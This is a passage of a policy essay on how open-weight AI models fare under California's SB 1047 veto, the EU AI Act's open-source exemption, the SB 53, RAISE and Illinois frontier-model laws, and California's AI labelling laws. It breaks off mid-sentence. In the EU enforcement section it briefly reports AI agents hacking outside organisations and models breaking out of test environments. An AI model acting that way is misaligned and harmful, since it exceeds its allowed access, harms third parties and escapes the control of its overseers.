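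Lofgren's other objection, about kill switches, was weak. She argued that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could turn off at any time, but thousands of businesses already build on hosted models, which the companies offering them can turn off. Wiener replied that the shutdown duty ended once the model left the developer's possession, "for example, after it has been open-sourced". He described the bill's purpose fairly, but the July wording was less clear than he suggested, and the August amendment clarified it.

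On liability, the supporters' explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* answered that developers could open-source any covered model after testing it for safety and making a reasonable judgement about the results. Most open developers would not have needed to do this, since their models were far below the thresholds. For the few whose models might reach them, whether they could open-source would have depended on the test results.

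The bill would in effect have banned publishing the weights of a covered model that could give serious help with a biological weapon. A company that published them would give up control of the model and would struggle to show that the remaining risk was reasonable, while a company that only hosted the model would keep control and might persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. If a covered model lacked such a capability even after determined fine-tuning, the developer could have published the weights and kept the test records.

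The bill would therefore have ended open release only for some very large and dangerous models, which was its purpose and a much smaller effect than opponents predicted. The final text also limited developers' responsibility for misuse by excluding harms based on information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled.

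The opponents' better argument was about uncertainty, since a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable for a model that anyone can alter. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They were right that developers cannot control their users, but the comparison fails for liability, because a word processor contributes almost nothing to a kidnapping. A company that gives away its weights earns little directly from each release, so even a modest risk of a lawsuit might have led it to keep the next model private.

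The August amendments did little about this. The $10 million threshold protected businesses that modify models, but it left the original developer responsible for more of the modified versions. The "reasonable care" standard helped publishers somewhat. The freedom to fine-tune Meta's models without legal duties would be of little use to startups if, as they feared, Meta stopped publishing its models.

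Some opponents also doubted that California could keep dangerous weights out. In a later letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats argued that people could publish modified models in another state and Californians could download them. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Wiener told Lofgren that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they trained their models. That would have covered every large American developer, but not a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

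### The veto

After the vote, opponents asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade association, did so on 12 September. *Open Letter*, an online petition, asked for a veto on the ground that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development".

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe and that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model. Finally,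 he argued that the rules lacked an empirical basis.

In his veto message, Newsom warned against curtailing innovation but did not mention open-source models, open weights, derivatives or the shutdown duty. The open-source campaign may have influenced his decision in private, but nothing in the message shows that it did.

Newsom's objection about small models conflicts with what open-source groups wanted. The $100 million floor kept most open developers out of the bill, but it would also have kept out a cheap but dangerous model, since no agency could lower it. A law based on his criticism would have had to cover more small models, including many that anyone can download. The criticism is sound, but it is a reason to add rules for dangerous small models rather than to drop the rules for large ones.

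In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. Newsom announced the same day that experts would help the state prepare new safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, also excludes some developers based on their size.

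## How the EU decided which models count as open, 2025 to 2026

California's legislature could leave "open source" undefined in the final SB 1047 because no developer's duties depended on the term, but under the EU's AI Act some do. The Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from documenting them and from appointing a representative in the EU, but it does not fully settle which licences qualify. The European Commission answered that question on 18 July 2025, two weeks before these duties took effect, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

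The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will follow the guidelines. A developer who reads the exemption more generously than the Commission may have to defend that reading in court.

### Uploading a model

The Commission decided that uploading a model to a public repository places it on the market, a question the negotiators had left open. Placing a model on the market makes a developer a "provider" with duties under the Act. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the hosting platform. If several people or organisations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the project. Six open-source groups had asked in 2023 who would be responsible for models built by volunteer groups with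 no legal entity, and this is probably not the answer they wanted.

Two limits exclude many small projects from the Act's rules for general-purpose models. First, the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. The guidelines do not define when a university's or hobbyist's release counts as commercial, and refer instead to the Commission's general guide to product rules. Second, the threshold for general-purpose models is 10^23 FLOP. The Commission changed the figure it had proposed in its consultation because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research nonprofits, and it considered such models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Falling below the threshold helps a small laboratory more than the open-source exemption does, because it also removes the copyright and training-data duties.

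### The licence

A model above the threshold has to pass three tests to qualify for the exemption. The first concerns its licence, which must give everyone four rights:

- **Access.** Anyone interested can obtain the model free of charge. The developer may verify users' identities for safety, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- **Use.** The developer may not charge for use or invoke its intellectual property to restrict it.
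- **Modification.** Anyone may alter the model without paying.
- **Distribution.** Anyone may pass on the model or an altered version, even under closed commercial terms.

The licence may require people to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. If any of the four rights is missing, the whole exemption is lost, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in its guide *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*

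A model under a noncommercial or research-only licence does not count as open, because the licence bars an entire class of uses. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly by the growth that open models can bring to the European economy, and a startup cannot build a product on a model that it may only study. The test depends only on what users may do with the model, whatever the developer's motives, which is hard on some academics. A university that publishes a model under a noncommercial licence, with no thought of profit, has to write the documentation, while a company that publishes one under an open-source licence to promote its other products does not.

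The Commission lists thresholds on user numbers among the restrictions that disqualify a licence. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require a separate licence only from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, which affects a handful of firms. Disqualifying such licences would be stricter than necessary if the exemption were meant only to help small firms build on models, because the cap doesn't affect them. The better justification is that a developer that can charge or refuse its strongest competitors has not opened the model to everyone.

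The Commission is more lenient about safety restrictions. Although it says a licence should not restrict use beyond credit and sharing terms, it allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on chemical weapons work would presumably qualify, but a long list of prohibited uses like those many companies attach to their models might not. The guidelines contain no example that would help a developer tell where the limit lies.

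### Public information and money

The second test requires the developer to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, clearly enough for others to run and alter the model. The information about use must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into an AI system. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must therefore publish some of the documentation that the exemption waives. A company that builds on an open model should at least learn what the model can do, though not how the developer tested it. The developer does not have to publish the training data or the training code.

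The third test is that the developer must not monetise the model. Charging for a download is the obvious case, but the Commission also counts:

- free academic use combined with paid commercial licences;
- paid support without which the model would not work;
- hosting the model only on the developer's own site, if visitors have to pay or see paid advertisements;
- requiring personal data in return for access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it.

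Under the last of these, a download form may ask for an email address to check who is downloading the weights, but not to build a marketing list.

A developer may sell optional support, extra tools and a premium version with advanced features, as long as the free model remains fully usable. This largely removes the worry that a company could lose the exemption by offering support contracts. It also suits the common practice of giving away one model and selling access to a better one.

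### Three releases

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and closed derivatives. The weights are free, and OpenAI has described the architecture and how to run the model. It sells access to other models, but that does not monetise this one. According to OpenAI's model card, training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that comes to

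2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is well below the systemic-risk threshold, although any compute that OpenAI spent on generating unpublished synthetic training data would have to be added. The model qualifies for the exemption.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, doesn't qualify as open because of the cap on large users. Meta also withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, including Scout, from people who live in the EU and companies based there, which conflicts with the right of access. This restriction probably doesn't take Meta outside the Act. A developer avoids becoming the provider only by clearly excluding all distribution and use in the EU, including in other companies' products, and Meta's terms let Europeans use products that others build with the model. Scout has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, so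 its training compute was roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Canadian company Cohere released Command A in March 2025 under a Creative Commons noncommercial licence and sells commercial access to it. The model fails both the licence test and the monetisation test. Cohere has not disclosed how many tokens it used for training, but with 111 billion parameters, the model would need about 15 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

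| Duty | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Scout | Command A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Lifted | Applies | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies | Applies |
| EU representative | Lifted | Applies | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training data | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperation with authorities | Applies | Applies | Applies |
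| Systemic-risk duties | Do not apply | Do not apply | Do not apply if below 10^25 FLOP |
| Deadline for compliance | From release | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |

The deadlines differ because developers have two extra years to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI missed that date by three days. The exemption for open models saves OpenAI little work, since it needs documentation and a representative for its hosted models anyway. A small American or Asian developer with a single open model would benefit much more.

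### Too narrow or too loose

Open-source groups have reasons to object that the definition is too broad or too narrow. The Open Source Initiative's long-standing rules for software licences forbid restrictions on fields of use, so a licence with the safety terms that the Commission accepts would not count as open source under them. gpt-oss-120b also falls short of the Initiative's requirements on training code and data. On this view, the EU calls models "open source" even though nobody outside the company could rebuild them. Other developers would have preferred a wider definition, such as one that includes licences with restrictions on use, as Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had requested in California.

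The complaint about training data would matter less if the summaries that open developers still have to publish were informative. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed published summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave the 38 it graded mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they used. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, so copyright owners cannot learn much from the summaries. The grades cover both closed and open models, and the lab set its own grading standard.

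People who worry mainly about safety find the tests too loose for another reason, which is that they don't cover what a model can do. Only the systemic-risk classification takes that into account, and it depends on compute figures that developers calculate themselves. Within the 30% margin the Commission allows, a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually used 1.17 × 10^25 and keep the exemption. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to check such figures, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Their request seems well founded, because a small difference in the estimate decides whether an open developer has all the duties or only a few.

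### When a downstream developer becomes a provider

Under the one-third rule, someone who retrains an open model takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer publishes a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A company now trains all the weights further on 200 billion tokens of legal texts:

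6 × (30 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) = 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 2% of the original compute, so the company has no duties as a provider of the model. It would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to become one.

If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which the same legal model just exceeds. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but not the tokens it was trained on. Open-source developers do not have to include training compute in the usage information they publish, and the exemption lifts the duty to record it for the authorities. A company that builds on a poorly described open model may therefore become a provider after using much less compute than one that builds on a well described model. A modifier that becomes a provider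 has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, and it can claim the open-source exemption if it publishes its version on qualifying terms.

California's SB 1047 eventually used a fixed amount of compute for this purpose. The European Commission chose a proportion because adding a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed amount would favour people who modify small models. It also argues that the original developer of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such heavy retraining will change the risks. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of lighter changes, which include most ways of removing safeguards.

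Anyone whose changes to a systemic-risk model pass the threshold becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and has to notify the Commission. If the compute used to train the original model is unknown, the threshold for such models is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

### Open models with systemic risk

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open models classed as posing systemic risk must still meet every duty. They may have to notify the Commission before training begins, because under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before the main run.

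After that, the developer must keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model is in use. For published weights this period has no obvious end, since people may run copies long after the developer has stopped working on the model, and the guidelines do not explain what continuous mitigation would involve. The duty to secure the model is easier to apply. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, but an open model's weights can only be stolen before release.

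A developer can argue in its notification that a model does not belong in the class. It must prove, using actual or forecast benchmark results and details of how it trained the model, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not count in the developer's favor, because the Commission considers them a way to reduce a risk that the model still poses. This rule is sensible for hosted models and essential for open models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

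The standard rises as the leading models improve. A developer that notifies the Commission in late 2026 of an open model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could point out that the leading models are far more capable. If the Commission accepts this, the model is no longer classed as posing systemic risk and can qualify for the open-source exemption again. The rule follows from the Act, which ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But it is a weak safeguard against misuse, because a model that could help someone break into a hospital's network in 2025 can still do so after better models appear, although defenders may have better tools by then.

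The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk when its training compute is below the threshold. The developer may request a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons, and may request another six months after each refusal.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

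The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent out requests for information. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their special duties. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) lists some of the subjects: how developers test for cybersecurity risks, what stops their models from taking unauthorised actions, and what they do when a model breaks out of its test environment.

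The requests went to more than 30 recipients, probably including some companies that publish open weights, since the copyright duty applies to them too. But the publicly known steps against named companies concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission sent both companies further questions in November, as Uuk recounts, and none of this depends on whether a model is open.

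Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models, has come closest to a dispute. In October 2025, a Dutch privacy investigation into election advice from chatbots appeared to show early violations of the Act by Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, according to *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This was a journalist's assessment of legal risk, and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

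The most visible gap among open developers is the missing training-data summary. AIAL judged that 20 models lacked one in August 2026, not counting those with a deadline in 2027. Among Chinese developers, it found a summary only from MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models. An open-source licence does not exempt developers from publishing a summary, but it makes the duty harder to enforce. A foreign developer with a qualifying open model does not need a representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have no contact there.

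Companies that build on other developers' models can now report suspected violations through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A company could complain that a developer with a noncommercial licence or a cap on users had wrongly claimed the exemption, and the Commission may first have to apply its licence test to a real model in response to such a complaint. A company would gain nothing by complaining that a properly exempt developer gave it no documentation.

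The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, did not ease these rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that it neither suspended nor postponed the duties for general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none to the open-source exemption. The amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A developer that publishes a model's weights and also runs a chatbot on the model now answers to the AI Office for both. If another company runs the chatbot, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority usually supervises the chatbot.

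## State laws that exempt by size and by institution, 2025 to 2026

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the largest AI models without distinguishing open models from closed ones. Whether they apply depends on a model's training compute and its developer's annual revenue, and New York also excludes universities. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it has applied since January 2026. The other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some Illinois duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

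### The two thresholds

California's enacted *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

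None of the three laws mentions open-source or open-weight models in its definitions or duties. But they still cover such models, because "deploying" a model means making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Customers of a hosted model cannot copy it, so the wording fits published weights at least as well as API access.

The revenue threshold probably helps specialist open developers, who earn little from models they give away. It does not help a company like Meta, because revenue from every source counts. The threshold also applies with a delay, so a startup that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 keeps the lighter duties until the end of 2027.

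### How California arrived at $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue threshold in early July 2025. Under the 8 July version, anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP was a "large developer" subject to every duty in the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the last amendments to 5 September, and by then the threshold was $500 million.

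The final law also introduced the lower tier. A company with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue would have had every duty under the 8 July version and none after the committee's change. Under the final law, it has the basic duties. The committee's change made no difference to a company with $200 million in revenue, but the final law removed most of its duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers who had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final text, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue test. It also dropped a clause on distillation, according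 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under that clause, the Act could cover models distilled from a frontier model, as many small open-weight models are.

### New York's exclusion for universities

The first draft, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. Under the next sentence, if a developer gave someone else full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient became the large developer.

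The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), is a scope exemption. It is narrower than the draft in requiring that the institution be in New York and that the research concern AI models. But it also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York universities share computing power, and does not limit that exemption to research.

The final law drops the draft's transfer rule, which matters if a university trains a frontier model and hands it to a company. Under the draft, a company that bought the model outright would have taken on all the duties of a large developer. A company that downloaded the weights under an open-source licence would not, because the university would have kept its rights. Under the final law, neither company becomes a frontier developer, because neither has trained a model. The university might lose its exemption if it sells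 the model, because a sale is hard to describe as academic research, and it would then have to publish a report on the model. Publishing the weights alongside a paper is much easier to defend as research.

This is less clear if the company trains the model further. A model's compute total includes the original training run, so anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model could count as a frontier developer. But the definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" that much compute, which suggests that only the company's own training counts. SB 53 has the same wording. If courts read it this way, neither a startup that adapts a published frontier model nor someone who removes its safeguards would have any duties under either state's law.

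California and Illinois do not exclude universities. A large private university with a hospital can take in more than $500 million a year, so it could count as a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model, though few universities could afford to. In Illinois, giving others access to a model mainly for research does not count as deploying it, so a laboratory can share a model with colleagues elsewhere without publishing a report.

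### Duties that suit published weights, and duties that disappeared

A developer that publishes weights can meet nearly all the remaining duties. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and decide whether to release a model. They can do this work before release. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model assists with weapons, commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

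Incident reporting also fits, because the duty covers only incidents the developer knows about. In the final New York text, the State Senate's *A. 9449*, the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has.

Several duties that would have been harder for open developers disappeared or shrank during drafting:

- **Shutdown.** SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down models they controlled. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 asked only that they disclose whether they could, and the final law does not ask even that.
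- **Security of weights.** The framework has to cover protection only for "unreleased" weights, so this duty ends on publication.
- **Incidents.** New York's first draft counted malicious or unauthorised use of a model as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final definition has no general category for misuse, and it counts unauthorised access to weights only if someone is injured or killed.

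Lawmakers may have made these changes partly because nobody can recall published weights, but they also wanted lighter laws after the SB 1047 veto.

New York's first draft prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was still in the version signed in December 2025, which Counsel Stack reproduces, but the March 2026 text repealed it. California's July version had no ban, but it required a developer whose release would pose a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead. The final law dropped this requirement. Both rules applied before release, so an open developer could have complied with them, and loss of control after release cannot explain their removal. A large developer can now publish weights that it found dangerous in its own tests without breaking any of the three laws, provided that its framework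 allows the release and it publishes a summary of the results.

### A company with $200 million in revenue

Suppose an independent company with $200 million in annual revenue publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model has twice the compute needed to count as a frontier model, but the company is below the revenue threshold. The table shows the company's duties if it releases the model in 2027, when all three laws apply.

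| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the Act | Yes |
| Safety framework and summary of risk assessments | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | No | No | No |
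| Registration with the state and a share of its costs | No | No | No |

The transparency report must give the company's website, a contact method, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms that this duty is not limited to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A model card, the description that developers usually post with a model, would satisfy it. The company does not have to test the model at all, or report whether it tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

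New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but this limit will rarely exclude a model whose weights anyone can download.

Even these duties have little force, because the penalties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to large frontier developers. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The company could fail to publish a report without risking a fine under any of the three laws. A California employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can still sue.

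If the same company had $600 million in revenue, it would need the framework and the risk summaries in all three states, although Illinois does not require the framework until 2028. It would also have to register in New York and Illinois. From 2028, Illinois would also require it to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this audit requirement the first of its kind.

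New York's June 2025 version would have treated the company with $200 million much more strictly. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, its model cost $200 million to train, double the spending threshold, so the ban on unreasonably risky releases would have applied to it.

### Supporters and former opponents

Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of SB 1047's three sponsors, also sponsored SB 53, together with the Secure AI Project. Some of SB 1047's opponents helped shape SB 53. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the three leaders of Newsom's working group on frontier models. SB 53 drew on the group's report, which recommended the emphasis on transparency and incident reports, though Li's role does not mean she endorsed the bill. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53.

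In July 2025 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

New York's bill met similar resistance. A coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* argued that annual audits would be a barrier to entry for "upstart" developers. The objection was weak because the bill covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on training. New York dropped the audits anyway, while Illinois adopted them for companies above the revenue threshold.

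### Does revenue say anything about danger?

Revenue describes the developer, but the danger depends on the model. California's working group had warned against relying on a single threshold. The passage that the Assembly committee quotes from the group's report mentions several alternatives to compute, including training cost, capability tests and number of users, all of which describe a model or its reach. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can afford, since an AI startup can raise billions from investors before it sells anything.

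Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because small models might prove as dangerous as large ones. That objection applies even more to SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold and also exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its duties.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature says the law is meant to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledges that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

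This is a reasonable defence of the compute threshold, which already excludes nearly every small business, but a poor one of the revenue threshold, because a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is probably not far behind the frontier. Sparing a young company annual audits may be fair, but publishing a summary of its safety tests would cost very little compared with the training run. Waiting is also riskier with open weights, because a law passed after their release cannot undo it.

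## Labelling laws and open models, 2024 to 2026

California's law on labelling AI-generated images, video and audio also began with a size threshold, based on number of users instead of revenue. In September 2026 the state removed the threshold, partly so that the law would cover people who modify open-source systems. Neither this law nor the EU's labelling rule exempts open models. Both require developers to mark what their systems generate, but a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot ensure that other people's copies keep marking their output.

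### What a hidden mark can withstand

A latent disclosure can be a record attached to the file or a hidden pattern, called a watermark, in the picture or sound. The main example of an attached record is Content Credentials, which WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that works on video evidence, calls the dominant technology in practice. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the file's exact bytes, so cropping a picture or saving it in another format breaks the link. A watermark can survive some of these changes. But according to *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, people can remove watermarks fairly easily with screenshots, compression or image editors. People can also fake a watermark by passing a real photograph through a generator that adds only the mark.

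Users of hosted models can remove the marks that identify pictures as AI-generated, but they have to do so one file at a time. With open weights, a single change to the model can leave every later picture unmarked.

A law that requires a mark to be very hard to remove may mean that the mark in a finished picture must be durable, which an open developer can try to achieve. It may instead mean that nobody must be able to stop the system from adding marks, which no publisher of weights can promise.

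### AB 3211 and SB 942

AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, was one of two labelling bills that California's legislature considered in 2024. It would have required developers to put "maximally indelible" watermarks in their systems' output and barred hosting platforms from offering systems that did not add them. Under a strict reading, platforms would have had to remove most downloadable image models. The Assembly passed the bill, and OpenAI then supported it in August, but the session ended without a Senate floor vote.

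SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, became law that September. It applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system publicly accessible in California with more than one million monthly visitors or users. They had to offer users a visible label, provide a free detection tool and include a latent disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. This disclosure had to identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. It also had to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

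The million-user floor was a threshold exclusion that worked better for websites than for downloadable models. Nobody can count the people who run copies of a model at home or through other companies' apps, and the law gave no method for estimating their number. Few modified versions of a model reach a million users, so most people who removed a model's marks and published the result were not covered providers.

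SB 942 required covered providers to make licensees agree by contract to keep the system's ability to add latent disclosures. If a provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

### AB 853 and hosting platforms

Wicks addressed hosting platforms again the following year in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor approved that October. The bill postponed SB 942's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform also may not "knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" under the law.

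The definition of a hosting platform has no minimum size and covers free services as well as paid ones. It includes Hugging Face, and also a university that keeps a few models on a public server. The definition is missing a word or two where it refers to "model weights a generative artificial intelligence system by a resident of the state". Lawmakers presumably meant downloads by Californians, which would cover practically every public site, but a platform's lawyer could argue that they meant systems made by Californians, which would exclude most models.

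The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for covered providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but the clause on daily penalties does not list hosting platforms. So a hosting platform that refuses to remove one model may owe only $5,000 in total, while a covered provider in breach for 30 days would owe $150,000.

### Why SB 1000 removed the user floor

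Becker introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026 to revise the law before it took effect. Every version of the bill removed the million-user floor. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2026), a May analysis, explains that this was meant to extend the disclosure duties to "those who download and modify open-source systems". The new definition covers a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system. It does not mention modification, whereas AB 2013, the state's law on training data, expressly covers substantial modification. But the analysis is good evidence of what the legislature meant.

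Another reason Becker gave was that marking costs little compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that trains an image generator from scratch, but much less convincing for someone who retrains a published model over a weekend, because setting up the marks may take longer than the training.

The bill also dropped the visible label. Becker argued that such labels lead people to assume anything unlabelled is real. Latent disclosures have the same problem once platforms display them, since a picture without one may come from a camera or from a model whose marks someone removed.

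### The dispute over revoking licences

SB 1000's early drafts shortened the deadline for revoking a licence from 96 hours to 48. The 9 June version extended it to 72 hours and limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees. It also stated that providers did not have to monitor or investigate anyone, but it required every licence to let the provider end a licensee's rights if the licensee's changes broke the law.

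Later that month, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in a letter asking for amendments. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so developers can safely build on one another's work. They also considered revocation unnecessary because the law already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. As an alternative, they pointed to the EU's code of practice on labelling, under which, according to GitHub, developers need only tell downstream users about best practices in the documentation.

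The argument about direct coverage was good, and the bill had strengthened it by removing the million-user floor. Without the floor, anyone who offers a modified system to the public is a covered provider, so the licence is no longer the only means of reaching most modifiers.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software licences, rejected the letter. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, gave its three main objections:

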